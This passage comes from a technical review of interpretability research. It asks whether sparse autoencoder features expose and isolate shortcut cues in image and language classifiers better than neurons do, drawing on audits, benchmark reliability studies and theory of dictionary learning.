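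The review of one CLIP model found 232 failure cases. In 76 of them the class name had two meanings, such as "crane", and in 78 CLIP seemed to respond to part of a compound name, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 came from text in the picture. Only 57 were visual shortcuts of the kind Neuhaus and colleagues had looked for. More detailed class descriptions helped with the ambiguous names but made no difference to the visual shortcuts.

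It is unclear how many of the 57 were new. The test set includes 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found in ImageNet, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 57 include them. If they do, the SAE search added only seven.

### Red skin as a sign of a harmless lesion

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a version of CLIP made for skin lesions. They trained a linear classifier on its representations to separate melanoma from other lesions, and trained an SAE on images from several years of the same public collection. Two of the most influential features, which accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output, responded to red or pink backgrounds.

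To test the shortcut, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test pictures. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. We would expect both changes if the classifier treats red as evidence against melanoma. This result is clearer evidence than the one in the SemanticLens study, where a red tint lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma pictures. But doubling the red channel is a drastic change, so the 20-point fall probably overstates how often redness misleads the classifier on ordinary pictures.

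The repair gives better evidence that the feature mattered. The researchers used the feature's activation to sort non-melanoma pictures into a very red group and a less red group, and took the difference between the groups' average representations as the direction for redness. In effect, the SAE feature supplied the labels for a concept activation vector. They then retrained the classifier with random shifts along the redness direction. After retraining, doubling the red channel lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

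But the neuron audit with SemanticLens had already found this shortcut in another network. The skin-lesion case therefore confirms that dictionary features can expose a real medical shortcut, but it doesn't show that they can expose one a neuron audit would miss.

### Following links between features

A feature near the end of the network may stand for the class itself, and then its label doesn't show how the network recognised the class. If the top feature for a freight-car picture is "freight car", the auditor has to look at the features that activated it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this by using SAEs in every layer to rewrite the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

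The method measures the importance of a link from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

(change in class score per unit of *d*) × (change in *d* per unit of *u*) × (activation of *u* − its median)

If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 3, the link contributes about 1.2 to the class score. The search starts with the most important features in the last layer, picks the earlier features with the strongest links to them, and repeats this step back to the first layer. The result is a small graph, or circuit. The circuit can also include each SAE's error, so an auditor can see when something important lies outside the dictionary.

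The researchers applied this to seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they took one picture that contained the cue, kept the three most important features per layer, and looked for the cue among them. They found it in all seven classes. For "freight car", the final feature depended on three earlier ones, for graffiti, containers and wheels.

They then ablated the shortcut features and repeated Neuhaus and colleagues' test with pictures that show only the cue. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points. SpuFix, which uses all the training pictures of a class, reached 0.917. One feature from one picture achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, which is strong evidence that these features carry much of the shortcut. The result is weaker evidence that an auditor would have found them, because the researchers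 knew which cue to look for and chose pictures that contained it.

The researchers compared features with neurons, but not in a search for shortcuts. In a blind test, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The researchers also built circuits from each and measured how much of the class score they could account for, averaged over different circuit sizes. In the standard vision transformer, feature circuits accounted for 94.1% and neuron circuits for 61.4%. An auditor who can inspect only a limited number of units would therefore cover more of the computation with features. But the residual stream is an unfavourable place for neurons. No ReLU acts on it directly, so features are less likely to line up with single neurons there than in the layers that most neuron audits inspect.

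Chen and colleagues tried to automate the search for suspicious links by using cross-layer transcoders instead of ordinary SAEs. A transcoder also has a dictionary of sparse features, but it learns to predict the outputs of certain network blocks, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. A cross-layer transcoder's features can affect several later layers, and the auditor can calculate the link between two features from the learned weights, without choosing an input image. The researchers call the resulting graph a global concept circuit.

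For each class, the audit starts with the feature that most influences the class score. It then compares how strongly each earlier feature is linked to that class feature with how often the two are active together in pictures of the class. A strong link between features that are rarely active together suggests a shortcut. The pictures come from ImageNet and two other datasets, so that the habits of one set of photographers matter less. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the audit identified graffiti and bird feeders as possible shortcuts for "freight car" and "hummingbird", respectively.

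These two results are encouraging, but Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported both, and Chen and colleagues present them as examples without a count over all the classes. Their rule can also produce false alarms, because two features whose directions overlap can have a strong link in the weights even if they are almost never active together. They correct for this by multiplying each link by how often its two features are active together, but this also weakens the links to rare cues, which the search is meant to find.

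The correction seems necessary because uncorrected links are a poor guide to what the network uses. Removing the ten features with the strongest uncorrected links lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 48%, while removing the ten with the strongest corrected links lowered it to 22%.

The same team tested transcoders against SAEs on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They compared the circuits for pictures with water and pictures with land, then ablated the features that appeared in only one circuit. For waterbirds on land, accuracy rose from 48% to 71% with the transcoder, but only to 53% with an ordinary SAE and 56% with a variant. The dictionaries had the same size and sparsity, so the kind of dictionary can matter a lot. The researchers already knew that the background was the shortcut, so the experiment tested whether they could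 repair the network rather than whether they could discover an unknown shortcut.

### Letting a language model judge the features

A cue that appears in nearly every picture of the class would pass both statistical rules. In the CLIP audit, its contribution would look normal for the class, and Chen and colleagues' rule would classify it as a legitimate cause. Judging the feature by what it means avoids this weakness.

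Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to make such judgements about chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers trained a classifier on 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so that the two were perfectly correlated.

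They trained an SAE with 12,288 features and *k* = 64 on the output of RAD-DINO, an image encoder for X-rays, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. Two versions of the language model then scored each feature from 0 to 10 without seeing any labels for drains. One, the tube agent, was told to look for tubes, drains and similar lines, and scored 24 features at 8 or higher. The other was told only to judge whether a feature marked something that isn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung. It scored 38 features at 8 or higher, including features for drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and image borders.

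The second agent is the better test of discovery because its instructions didn't ask specifically about drains. The researchers used its chosen features to estimate directions for the unwanted cues, and trained the classifier not to rely on them. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of disease and drain the classifier is least accurate on. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on data in which drains were equally common with and without the disease reached 56.0%. With either agent's directions, several versions of the method matched or exceeded 56.0%. Small differences above 56.0% mean little, though, because each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

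The method still relied indirectly on drain labels. To estimate the directions, the researchers took 600 X-rays from a set they had balanced by drain status and ranked them by the activation of the chosen features. They also chose the method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing which patients have a drain. An auditor who didn't know the shortcut could do neither. The perfect correlation also helped the drain features reach the shortlist of 120. If only a few of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, those features might not have been shortlisted.

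The agents spotted the drain but didn't isolate it in one feature. The tube agent selected 24 features, and a set of eight directions worked better than a single one. This was also true when the researchers used human labels for drains, so the agents mixing in other cues doesn't fully explain it. Drains differ in side, course and position, and Fel and colleagues suggest that a single direction may not capture all this variation. An auditor who ablated just one drain feature could easily conclude that drains hardly matter.

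### What a list of discoveries can show

None of these audits included a search of the same network's neurons for shortcuts under the same conditions, and none counted the shortcuts it missed. They also differ in how much the researchers knew in advance.

| Audit | Shortcuts | Known beforehand? | Comparison with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues, CLIP | 57 visual shortcuts | Many, perhaps most | Variety of concepts |
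| Dreyer and colleagues, skin lesions | Red background | Yes, from another network's neurons | None |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Cues in seven ImageNet classes | Yes | Interpretability and share of the class score |
| Chen and colleagues | Graffiti and bird feeders | Yes | None |
| Fel and colleagues | Chest drains | Yes, built into the data | None |

A discovery can show that an SAE is able to represent a given shortcut in a form people recognise. If changing the feature also changes the network's answers, the discovery shows that the network uses the shortcut, but not every discovery has been tested this way. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) found a feature for hands in the object detector Grounding DINO. It was often active when the detector reported a knife or a phone, even in pictures where the object was missing or unclear.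 That makes hands a plausible shortcut, but they inferred it from example pictures without ablating the feature, so the detector may have relied on something else that hands and phones have in common.

A list of confirmed shortcuts, however long, doesn't show how many the search missed. The 57 visual shortcuts found in CLIP could be nearly all that it has or a small fraction. Checking whether the search rediscovers known cues is useful, but this test favours cues that earlier methods could find. An audit with principal components had already found the graffiti and bird-feeder cues, so rediscovering them provides little evidence about shortcuts that only a sparse dictionary could reveal. Graffiti is also much easier to recognise in a circuit after reading that freight-car classifiers rely on it.

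To measure misses, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know, and an auditor who doesn't know them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to this, although it searches for recurring concepts in explanations of sound recordings and doesn't depend on the network's internals. The researchers planted five misleading correlations in the training data and found that the classifiers had learned to use four of them. The method described three of the four clearly, but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for classifiers without a shortcut. Four shortcuts are too few for a reliable miss rate, but the test did reveal a partial failure, which a list of successes would leave out.

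## Do dictionary features isolate shortcuts better than neurons do in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, researchers know the shortcut from the start, so they can measure how well a method's units isolate it. They train a classifier on data where a cue always accompanies the right answer, and use each method to pick the units that seem to carry the cue. Then they ablate those units and test the classifier on data where the cue doesn't help. If the units capture the shortcut and nothing else, the classifier stops relying on the cue and still does its task.

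Ablating neurons can fail in two ways. If a shortcut is spread over many neurons, ablating a few of them barely weakens it. If a neuron responds to both the shortcut and something harmless, such as dogs' faces, ablating it also removes a response that the network may need. A dictionary feature for the shortcut alone would avoid both problems.

The meaning of a good result depends on the baseline. If dictionary features isolate a shortcut better than neurons do, auditors have a reason to inspect features instead. A direction fitted with labelled examples of the cue is harder to beat, but only someone who already suspects the cue can fit one. Any method should at least beat a random direction, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction can alter a network's answer.

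### A classifier that learns gender instead of profession

The most direct comparison with neurons comes from an experiment on a language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to separate professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

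The classifier was linear and used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. The activations came from near the end of the model and were averaged over all the words of a biography.

The researchers then applied a method they call SHIFT. They had trained SAEs at many points in the model, including the embedding, which is the list of numbers the model first assigns to each word or piece of a word. For every dictionary feature, they estimated how much ablating it (setting it to zero) would change the classifier's performance, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. For each of these, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at which words became more or less likely when they ablated it.

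They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse) because it was relevant. They ablated the 55 irrelevant features and, as an optional last step, retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

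SHIFT needs no gender labels and no biographies of male nurses or female professors, so it is closer to a real audit than a test that uses labels to choose features is. But the researchers who judged the features knew which shortcut they had planted.

They planned to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons that mattered. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to anything with a capital letter or a number. They couldn't tell whether such a neuron had more to do with gender or profession.

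Instead, they used the gender labels in the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated those. They call this the neuron skyline, since using the labels should make it a ceiling for what a person could achieve with 55 neurons. The feature skyline selects 55 dictionary features in the same way. Two other classifiers serve as reference points. Concept Bottleneck Probing uses only a biography's similarity to 20 task-related words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The oracle is trained on balanced data.

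| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if we read "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". The best value is 50%, because a perfect profession classifier would match gender half the time on balanced data. SHIFT came close to 50%, while the neuron skyline was still at 73.2%.

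The first two columns also show how each classifier did when gender pointed to the wrong profession. With four groups of equal size,

accuracy on male nurses and female professors = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50

accuracy on male professors and female nurses = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50

This gives 24.5% for the original classifier on the people who break the pattern and 99.3% on those who fit it. After neuron ablation, the values are 52.3% and 98.7%, a gap of 46 points. After SHIFT, they are 84.5% and 92.5%, a gap of 8 points.

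The feature skyline's worst-group accuracy doesn't fit this arithmetic. The skyline's first two values imply 84.2% accuracy on male nurses and female professors together, so if one of those groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. The other pair of groups has the same problem. Either one of the three numbers is wrong or they come from different samples. So it would be risky to conclude that the researchers' judgement worked better than gender labels.

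### Was it a fair comparison with neurons?

The neuron skyline had access to gender labels, which was a big advantage, but it still did much worse than SHIFT. This is good evidence that 55 dictionary features can isolate gender better than 55 neurons can in this model.

But ablating equal numbers of features and neurons may not be fair. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, and a shortcut can be spread over many neurons. On a grammar task in the same model, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, whereas fewer than 100 features and SAE error terms accounted for most of it. (The error terms make this comparison uneven too, because each contains everything an SAE fails to reproduce at that point.) If gender is spread as widely as grammar, 55 neurons would be far too few.

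The single result for 55 neurons doesn't show whether the same neurons carry both gender and profession. Ablating 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons and recording both accuracies each time would be more informative. If gender accuracy fell to 50% while profession accuracy stayed high, the neurons would carry gender separately, just in greater numbers. If profession accuracy fell too, the same neurons would carry both.

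The comparison also put neurons at a disadvantage because Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of the model's activations as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs. Features are less likely to line up with these coordinates than with the neurons that auditors of image classifiers usually inspect. The ablations differed too, since the researchers set neurons to their average value but features to zero.

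For an audit, the failed attempt to interpret the neurons may matter more than the skyline, because an auditor who can't interpret a unit has no way to decide whether it is a shortcut. Machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety also rated how interpretable the 30 most influential units for the biography task were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. Among randomly chosen units, the averages were 52.8 for features and 32.6 for neurons. These raters may have found features easier to read than other people would, but the 45-point gap among the influential units is large.

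### The shortcut was mostly a list of words

*Sparse Feature Circuits* reports an early result on a very small model, and later work found that the task was easier than it looked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI safety forum Alignment Forum, split the 55 ablated features into 10 from the embedding and 45 from the rest of the model. Ablating only the 10 embedding features gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% of full SHIFT. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

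The embedding represents each word separately, before the model combines them, so most of the improvement came from features that could do little more than recognise words such as "she" and "his". The post also describes a much simpler remedy, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. A classifier built on an early layer then reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, without an SAE. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deletion gave only 86.5%.

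Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the shortcut, and SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. But an auditor could probably have found this shortcut without a dictionary. In another language model, the post reports, a classifier worked well when it used only the averaged embeddings. A linear classifier of that kind adds up one fixed contribution per word:

score = average over the words of (classifier's weights · embedding of the word) + constant

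The auditor can calculate this contribution for every word in the vocabulary and sort the list. If the classifier relies on gender, pronouns should be near the top.

This makes the comparison with neurons less informative. There is no particular reason for "she" to have its own coordinate in the embedding, so neurons there are a weak baseline, whereas a dictionary for the embedding only needs entries for common words or groups of words. Neither case is much like finding a watermark feature deep in an image classifier, where the network has to compute the feature from many pixels and no list of inputs would reveal it. The post concludes only that this dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It notes that later studies with more complex datasets have had promising results, though in settings that are still fairly artificial.

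One such study, Shan and Mueller's *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), used Gemma-2-9B, a model more than a hundred times larger. It tested whether ablating features could remove demographic stereotypes without removing the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. This is a stricter test of isolation, because the features for a stereotype must be separate from those for the group. Ablating the features with the largest estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model recognised names as accurately as before. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by how strongly they correlated with the bias worked better. So dictionary features can isolate some biases in a larger model, but the best way to choose them depends on the bias, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which method to use. The study compared ways of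 choosing features, so it doesn't show how neurons would have done.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

SHIFT needs a person to judge every feature, so it is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned it into an automatic score called Spurious Correlation Removal in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). They used Bias in Bios and a set of Amazon reviews, in which the product category and the customer's rating replace profession and gender.

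A program first ranks the dictionary features by

attribution = (feature's direction · classifier's weights) × (average activation in one class − average activation in the other)

Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.2 with the weights, and its average activation is 3 for nurses and 0.5 for professors. Its attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.5. A feature that is equally active in both classes gets an attribution of zero, however strong it is.

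There are two ways to decide which high-ranking features to ablate. In one, a language model reads examples for each feature and picks out those that have nothing to do with the task, as the researchers did in SHIFT. In the other, the program trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut itself, such as gender, and takes the features with the highest attribution for that classifier. The score is then

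(A_abl − A_base) ÷ (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the ablation closed the whole gap. With the numbers from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, SHIFT before retraining scores

(88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 ÷ 31.1 = 0.86

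and the neuron skyline scores 13.6 ÷ 31.1 = 0.44.

The formula uses only overall accuracy, so it can't distinguish an ablation that leaves the shortcut in place from one that removes the shortcut but damages the task. The neuron skyline's 75.5% accuracy averages 98.7% on the biographies that fit the pattern and 52.3% on those that don't, so the classifier still relies heavily on gender. A classifier that ignored gender but was right 75.5% of the time in every group would also score 0.44.

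The language model's judgements agreed only moderately with a person's. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the model tended to miss real connections between features and concepts. However, scores with and without the model's filter were closely related (correlation 0.81), and Karvonen and colleagues recommend the version with shortcut labels as a fast substitute. That may be reasonable for comparing dictionaries, but this version doesn't require anyone to recognise that a feature is a shortcut, which was the part of SHIFT that most resembled an audit.

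In Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries with newer designs, including top-k, scored higher than those with the older L1 penalty. The best ones had between 20 and 100 features active at a time. Scores also rose as the dictionaries trained, which the researchers took as a sign that the test measures something real. The comparison had shifted from features against neurons to one dictionary against another. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also compares dictionaries, analysing the same biography classifier once with a general-purpose SAE and once with a finetuned one.

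### Is the score reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested Spurious Correlation Removal and other scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs of language models. It recommends that researchers stop using Spurious Correlation Removal.

One problem is that the scores are noisy. Chanin scored the same dictionary five times, changing only the test's random seed. When the test ablated ten features, the average score was 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. At that noise level, two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by about 0.031 for a single run of each to show that one is better. With 500 features ablated, they would have to differ by 0.086. Chanin also trained four similar variants of one design from three starting seeds each, and a different variant had the best ten-feature score for each seed.

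The score also got worse as some dictionaries got more training. With 500 ablated features, it fell during training, and with ten it still fell for two of the four dictionaries in one comparison. This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who saw the score improve with training. But their training runs were several times shorter, and most of the improvement came in the first tenth of training, so the score may rise early and fall later. The two studies also used different layers of Gemma-2-2B and ablated different numbers of features, so training length may not fully explain the difference.

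The most serious problem appeared in a test with known features. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations, each a sum of some of 16,384 known directions, and calculated how closely each dictionary matched the true features. A good score should be higher for dictionaries that match better. The rank correlation between score and match was 0.65 with ten ablated features, but −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so in the last two cases the better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with ten ablated features, a perfect dictionary built directly from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

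A perfect dictionary might score badly because the test ablates a fixed number of entries. If the dictionary has one entry for the shortcut, ablating ten entries removes the shortcut and nine other things, some of which the classifier may need. A worse dictionary that divides the shortcut among ten entries would lose less. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the test penalises dictionaries for isolating a shortcut in a single entry, which is what an auditor wants.

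The correlation at ten features also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied how the artificial activations were built. Each variant used a single seed, so part of that range is noise. Artificial activations may also differ from a real model's in ways that matter.

The result for SHIFT still holds. The gap between SHIFT's 0.86 and the neuron skyline's 0.44 is several times larger than the noise Chanin measured, though on a different model. A person also chose the 55 features one by one, so SHIFT didn't have to ablate a fixed number. Chanin's study does cast doubt on small differences between dictionaries, so an auditor shouldn't choose an SAE because it scores a few hundredths higher on this test.

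### Dictionary features against directions fitted with labels

The most reliable score in Chanin's study is for a simpler task, detecting a concept with a classifier that uses only a handful of dictionary features. The score covers 113 datasets and is almost the same on every run. The test is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), which compared such classifiers with plain logistic regression on the model's activations. According to Chanin's summary, the dictionary features did worse when training data was scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test data came from a different distribution from the training data.

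The change of distribution matters most here, because that is when a shortcut causes errors. On average, dictionary features didn't do well there, though one might expect them to, since a classifier that uses a few clean concepts has fewer accidental cues. Chanin also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which a difference of means (the average activation with a concept minus the average without it) steered a model's output better than SAE features did, and a Google DeepMind report that found similar weaknesses on a safety-related task.

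These results don't show that neurons are better than dictionary features. Pahde and colleagues found that, in medical images, a direction fitted with labels generally beat the best single neuron too. Comparing dictionary features with labelled directions is still useful because it shows how much information about a concept a few features miss. If logistic regression detects the concept better from the full activations than from those few features, ablating those features may leave part of the shortcut intact.

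The previous section's image ablations, on seven ImageNet classes and on Waterbirds, also tested isolation with a known cue, but neither experiment compared its dictionary with neurons on that cue. On Waterbirds, a transcoder did much better than an ordinary SAE, which shows that results can depend heavily on which dictionary researchers train.

### Fifteen dictionaries for one shortcut

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured this dependence directly in an audit of AION-1, a transformer trained on images, spectra and catalogue data from sky surveys. One of the model's inputs is a detection mask, which marks where the survey's software found an object. The mask doesn't record light, so it shouldn't determine how bright a galaxy is. But when Kendiukhov moved the mask by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the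 model's median estimate of a galaxy's brightness in green light fell from 6.71 to 1.55 units.

This shortcut can cause errors in practice. The software had failed to mark the object in the centre in 3.68% of 5,000 real image cutouts.

The test of isolation worked by repair instead of ablation. Kendiukhov gave the model a displaced mask, added a chosen direction to the activations halfway through the encoder, and measured how much of the lost brightness came back:

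recovery = (estimate with the added direction − estimate with the displaced mask) ÷ (estimate with the correct mask − estimate with the displaced mask)

For example, if adding the direction raised the estimate from 1.55 to 4.13, the recovery would be 50%. Adding a direction that carries the model's response to the mask should restore most of the estimate.

Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs on the same activations. They had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 entries, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time, and he trained the 32-active setting with three different seeds for each dictionary size. From each SAE he took the features that were much more active with a correct mask than with a displaced one, and combined them into a direction. He mainly compared these directions with the difference between the mean activations for correct and displaced masks, which takes a single subtraction. He also tested principal components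 and a random direction, and gave every direction the same length.

The difference of means recovered 64.3%. The dictionaries recovered between 26.0% and 74.7%, with a median of 52.2%, and 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of means. Only one did better than principal components, which recovered 68.1% to 73.4% depending on how many of them he used. The dictionaries with 32 active features show how much the random seed mattered:

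| Entries in the dictionary | Recovery with seed 0 (%) | Recovery with seed 1 (%) | Recovery with seed 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 45.5 |
| 8,192 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| 32,768 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 52.2 |

For the smallest dictionary, changing only the seed moved the result by 18.4 points, more than the 12-point gap between the median dictionary and the difference of means. The best dictionary, at 74.7%, had 32,768 entries with 16 active. Kendiukhov tried that setting with only one seed, so a second training run might well have done worse.

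Reconstruction error, which researchers commonly use to choose a dictionary, didn't help to identify the good ones. The dictionary that reproduced the activations most accurately recovered 53.5%. The one that did best on the recovery test left nearly three times as much variance unexplained, and only about a tenth of its entries were ever active.

The difference of means has a built-in advantage in this test because it is by definition the average change that the displaced mask causes, so adding it back is close to an ideal repair. The methods could rank differently in a test that ablated a shortcut instead. Kendiukhov also chose the dictionary features by how much their activations differed, not by their measured effect on the estimate, and a better choice might have raised their recovery. The audit is a single-author preprint about one shortcut in one layer. A language model wrote the code,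 ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, though he describes extensive checks of the numbers. Training wasn't exactly repeatable on his hardware, which may account for some of the differences between seeds.

All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, which recovered 13.4% of the lost brightness. This comparison is necessary because large changes raise the brightness estimate almost regardless of direction. In a separate experiment, when Kendiukhov doubled the size of the intervention, even a random direction recovered 66%. So every dictionary contained some information about the mask, but an auditor who trained the weakest one would have recovered only 26% and could easily have concluded that the mask had a minor influence on the model.

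## Why can a sparse dictionary miss or blur a shortcut?

The 15 dictionaries in the astronomy audit came from the same activations but captured very different amounts of the same shortcut. Most of the problems that arise when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary affect every kind of concept. Shortcuts have an extra problem because they appear together with the class they predict, and an SAE can often lower its training loss by giving two things that appear together a single dictionary entry.

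### A tag that always comes with a horse

Suppose a layer represents "horse" with the direction *c* and the photographer's tag with the direction *s*, both of length 1. The two directions are perpendicular, as was usual for features that appeared together in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. If every horse picture carries the tag and both features have strength 1, the activations for a horse picture are *x* = *c* + *s*.

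A dictionary with separate entries for *c* and *s* reproduces *x* exactly with two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2*λ*. A single merged entry can also reproduce *x* exactly. It must have length 1, so its direction is (*c* + *s*) ÷ √2 and its activation is √2. This lowers the penalty to 1.41*λ*, so training favours the merged entry. A top-k SAE has no such penalty, but a merged entry takes up one of its *k* places instead of two.

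The merged entry's top images all show horses, so an auditor would probably label it "horse". Ablating it would lower the network's score for "horse", as ablating a true horse feature would, so the test wouldn't reveal the tag either.

Pictures that show only the horse or only the tag change how the dictionaries compare. If a dictionary can reproduce the picture exactly, the table gives the sum of the activations. Otherwise, it gives the smallest squared error the dictionary can reach.

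| Entries in the dictionary | Horse with tag | Horse alone | Tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.41 | Error of 0.5 | Error of 0.5 |
| Horse, tag | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, merged | 1.41 | 1 | Error of 0.5 |
| Horse, tag, merged | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Including pictures of horses without the tag in the data isn't enough to make a sparse dictionary learn a separate entry for the tag. The dictionary can use one entry for horses without the tag and a merged entry for horses with it, which gives a lower sparsity penalty than separate "horse" and "tag" entries. An attentive auditor who compared the two entries' top images might notice the difference, but couldn't remove the tag without also removing the horse.

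Compared with separate entries for horse and tag, the merged entry raises the loss only on pictures of the tag without a horse, by about 0.5 each. It lowers the loss by 0.59*λ* for each tagged horse. With *λ* = 0.1, separate entries have the lower loss only if there are at least about 12 tags without a horse for every 100 tagged horses. With *λ* = 0.01, about one is enough. Training can also produce something in between, with a tag entry that leans towards "horse".

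If the dictionary has room for all three entries, using them all gives the sparsest description of every kind of picture, but it can mislead an auditor badly. The tag now has its own entry, whose top images clearly show tags. On pictures of tagged horses, however, this entry is inactive because the merged entry activates instead. An auditor who ablates the tag entry on horse pictures will see no change and may conclude that the network ignores the tag.

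Real pictures are less extreme than this example. If the strengths of the horse and the tag vary independently, a single merged direction leaves an error on most pictures, which favours separate entries. Still, the example is a reason to train the dictionary on more than the classifier's training images, where the shortcut and the class occur together. The auditor can run any images through the network, and a large, mixed collection is more likely to contain the cue without the class. But the cue may become so rare in that collection that the dictionary has no entry for it.

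### What the training objective rules out

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a general version of this result for ideal dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. He asks which pairs of entries can coexist when no small change would reduce the loss.

Take two entries, A and B, and consider only the images on which A is inactive. Rescale B's activation by subtracting its average and dividing by that average, so that −1 means that B is inactive and positive values mean that it is more active than usual. The condition is

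−cos(A, B) must lie within the range of B's rescaled activations on these images

If B is sometimes strongly active without A, the range is wide and most angles between the two directions are allowed. If B is never active without A, the range shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, so A and B have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain an entry that is active only when another entry is active.

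Dorrell's example is a "dog" entry and a "labrador" entry. If a tag appears only on horses, the tagged horses are a subset of all horses, just as labradors are a subset of dogs, so an optimal dictionary can't have one entry for all horses and another for the tag.

A sparse dictionary can avoid the problem by feature splitting, which replaces a broad entry such as "dog" with several narrow ones such as "labrador" and "poodle". It can also use feature absorption, which keeps the broad entry but leaves it inactive wherever a narrower one applies. In language models, for instance, an entry for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because "short" has its own entry. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

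He derives a similar condition for what a dictionary may leave out. If it has an entry for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" entry must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular, so the reconstruction error can't contain all of it. Suppose a fifth of the horses carry the tag and the dictionary has only one entry for horses. Ignoring the penalty, the direction that reproduces these pictures best is about 13 degrees from "horse" towards the tag. The horse entry then includes the tag, but too weakly for anyone to notice it in the top images.

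Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model. He found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active entries on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. So the theory seems to describe at least one real dictionary. However, the theory covers only the L1 objective, and a dictionary can satisfy the conditions without being the right one.

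### Too few active entries

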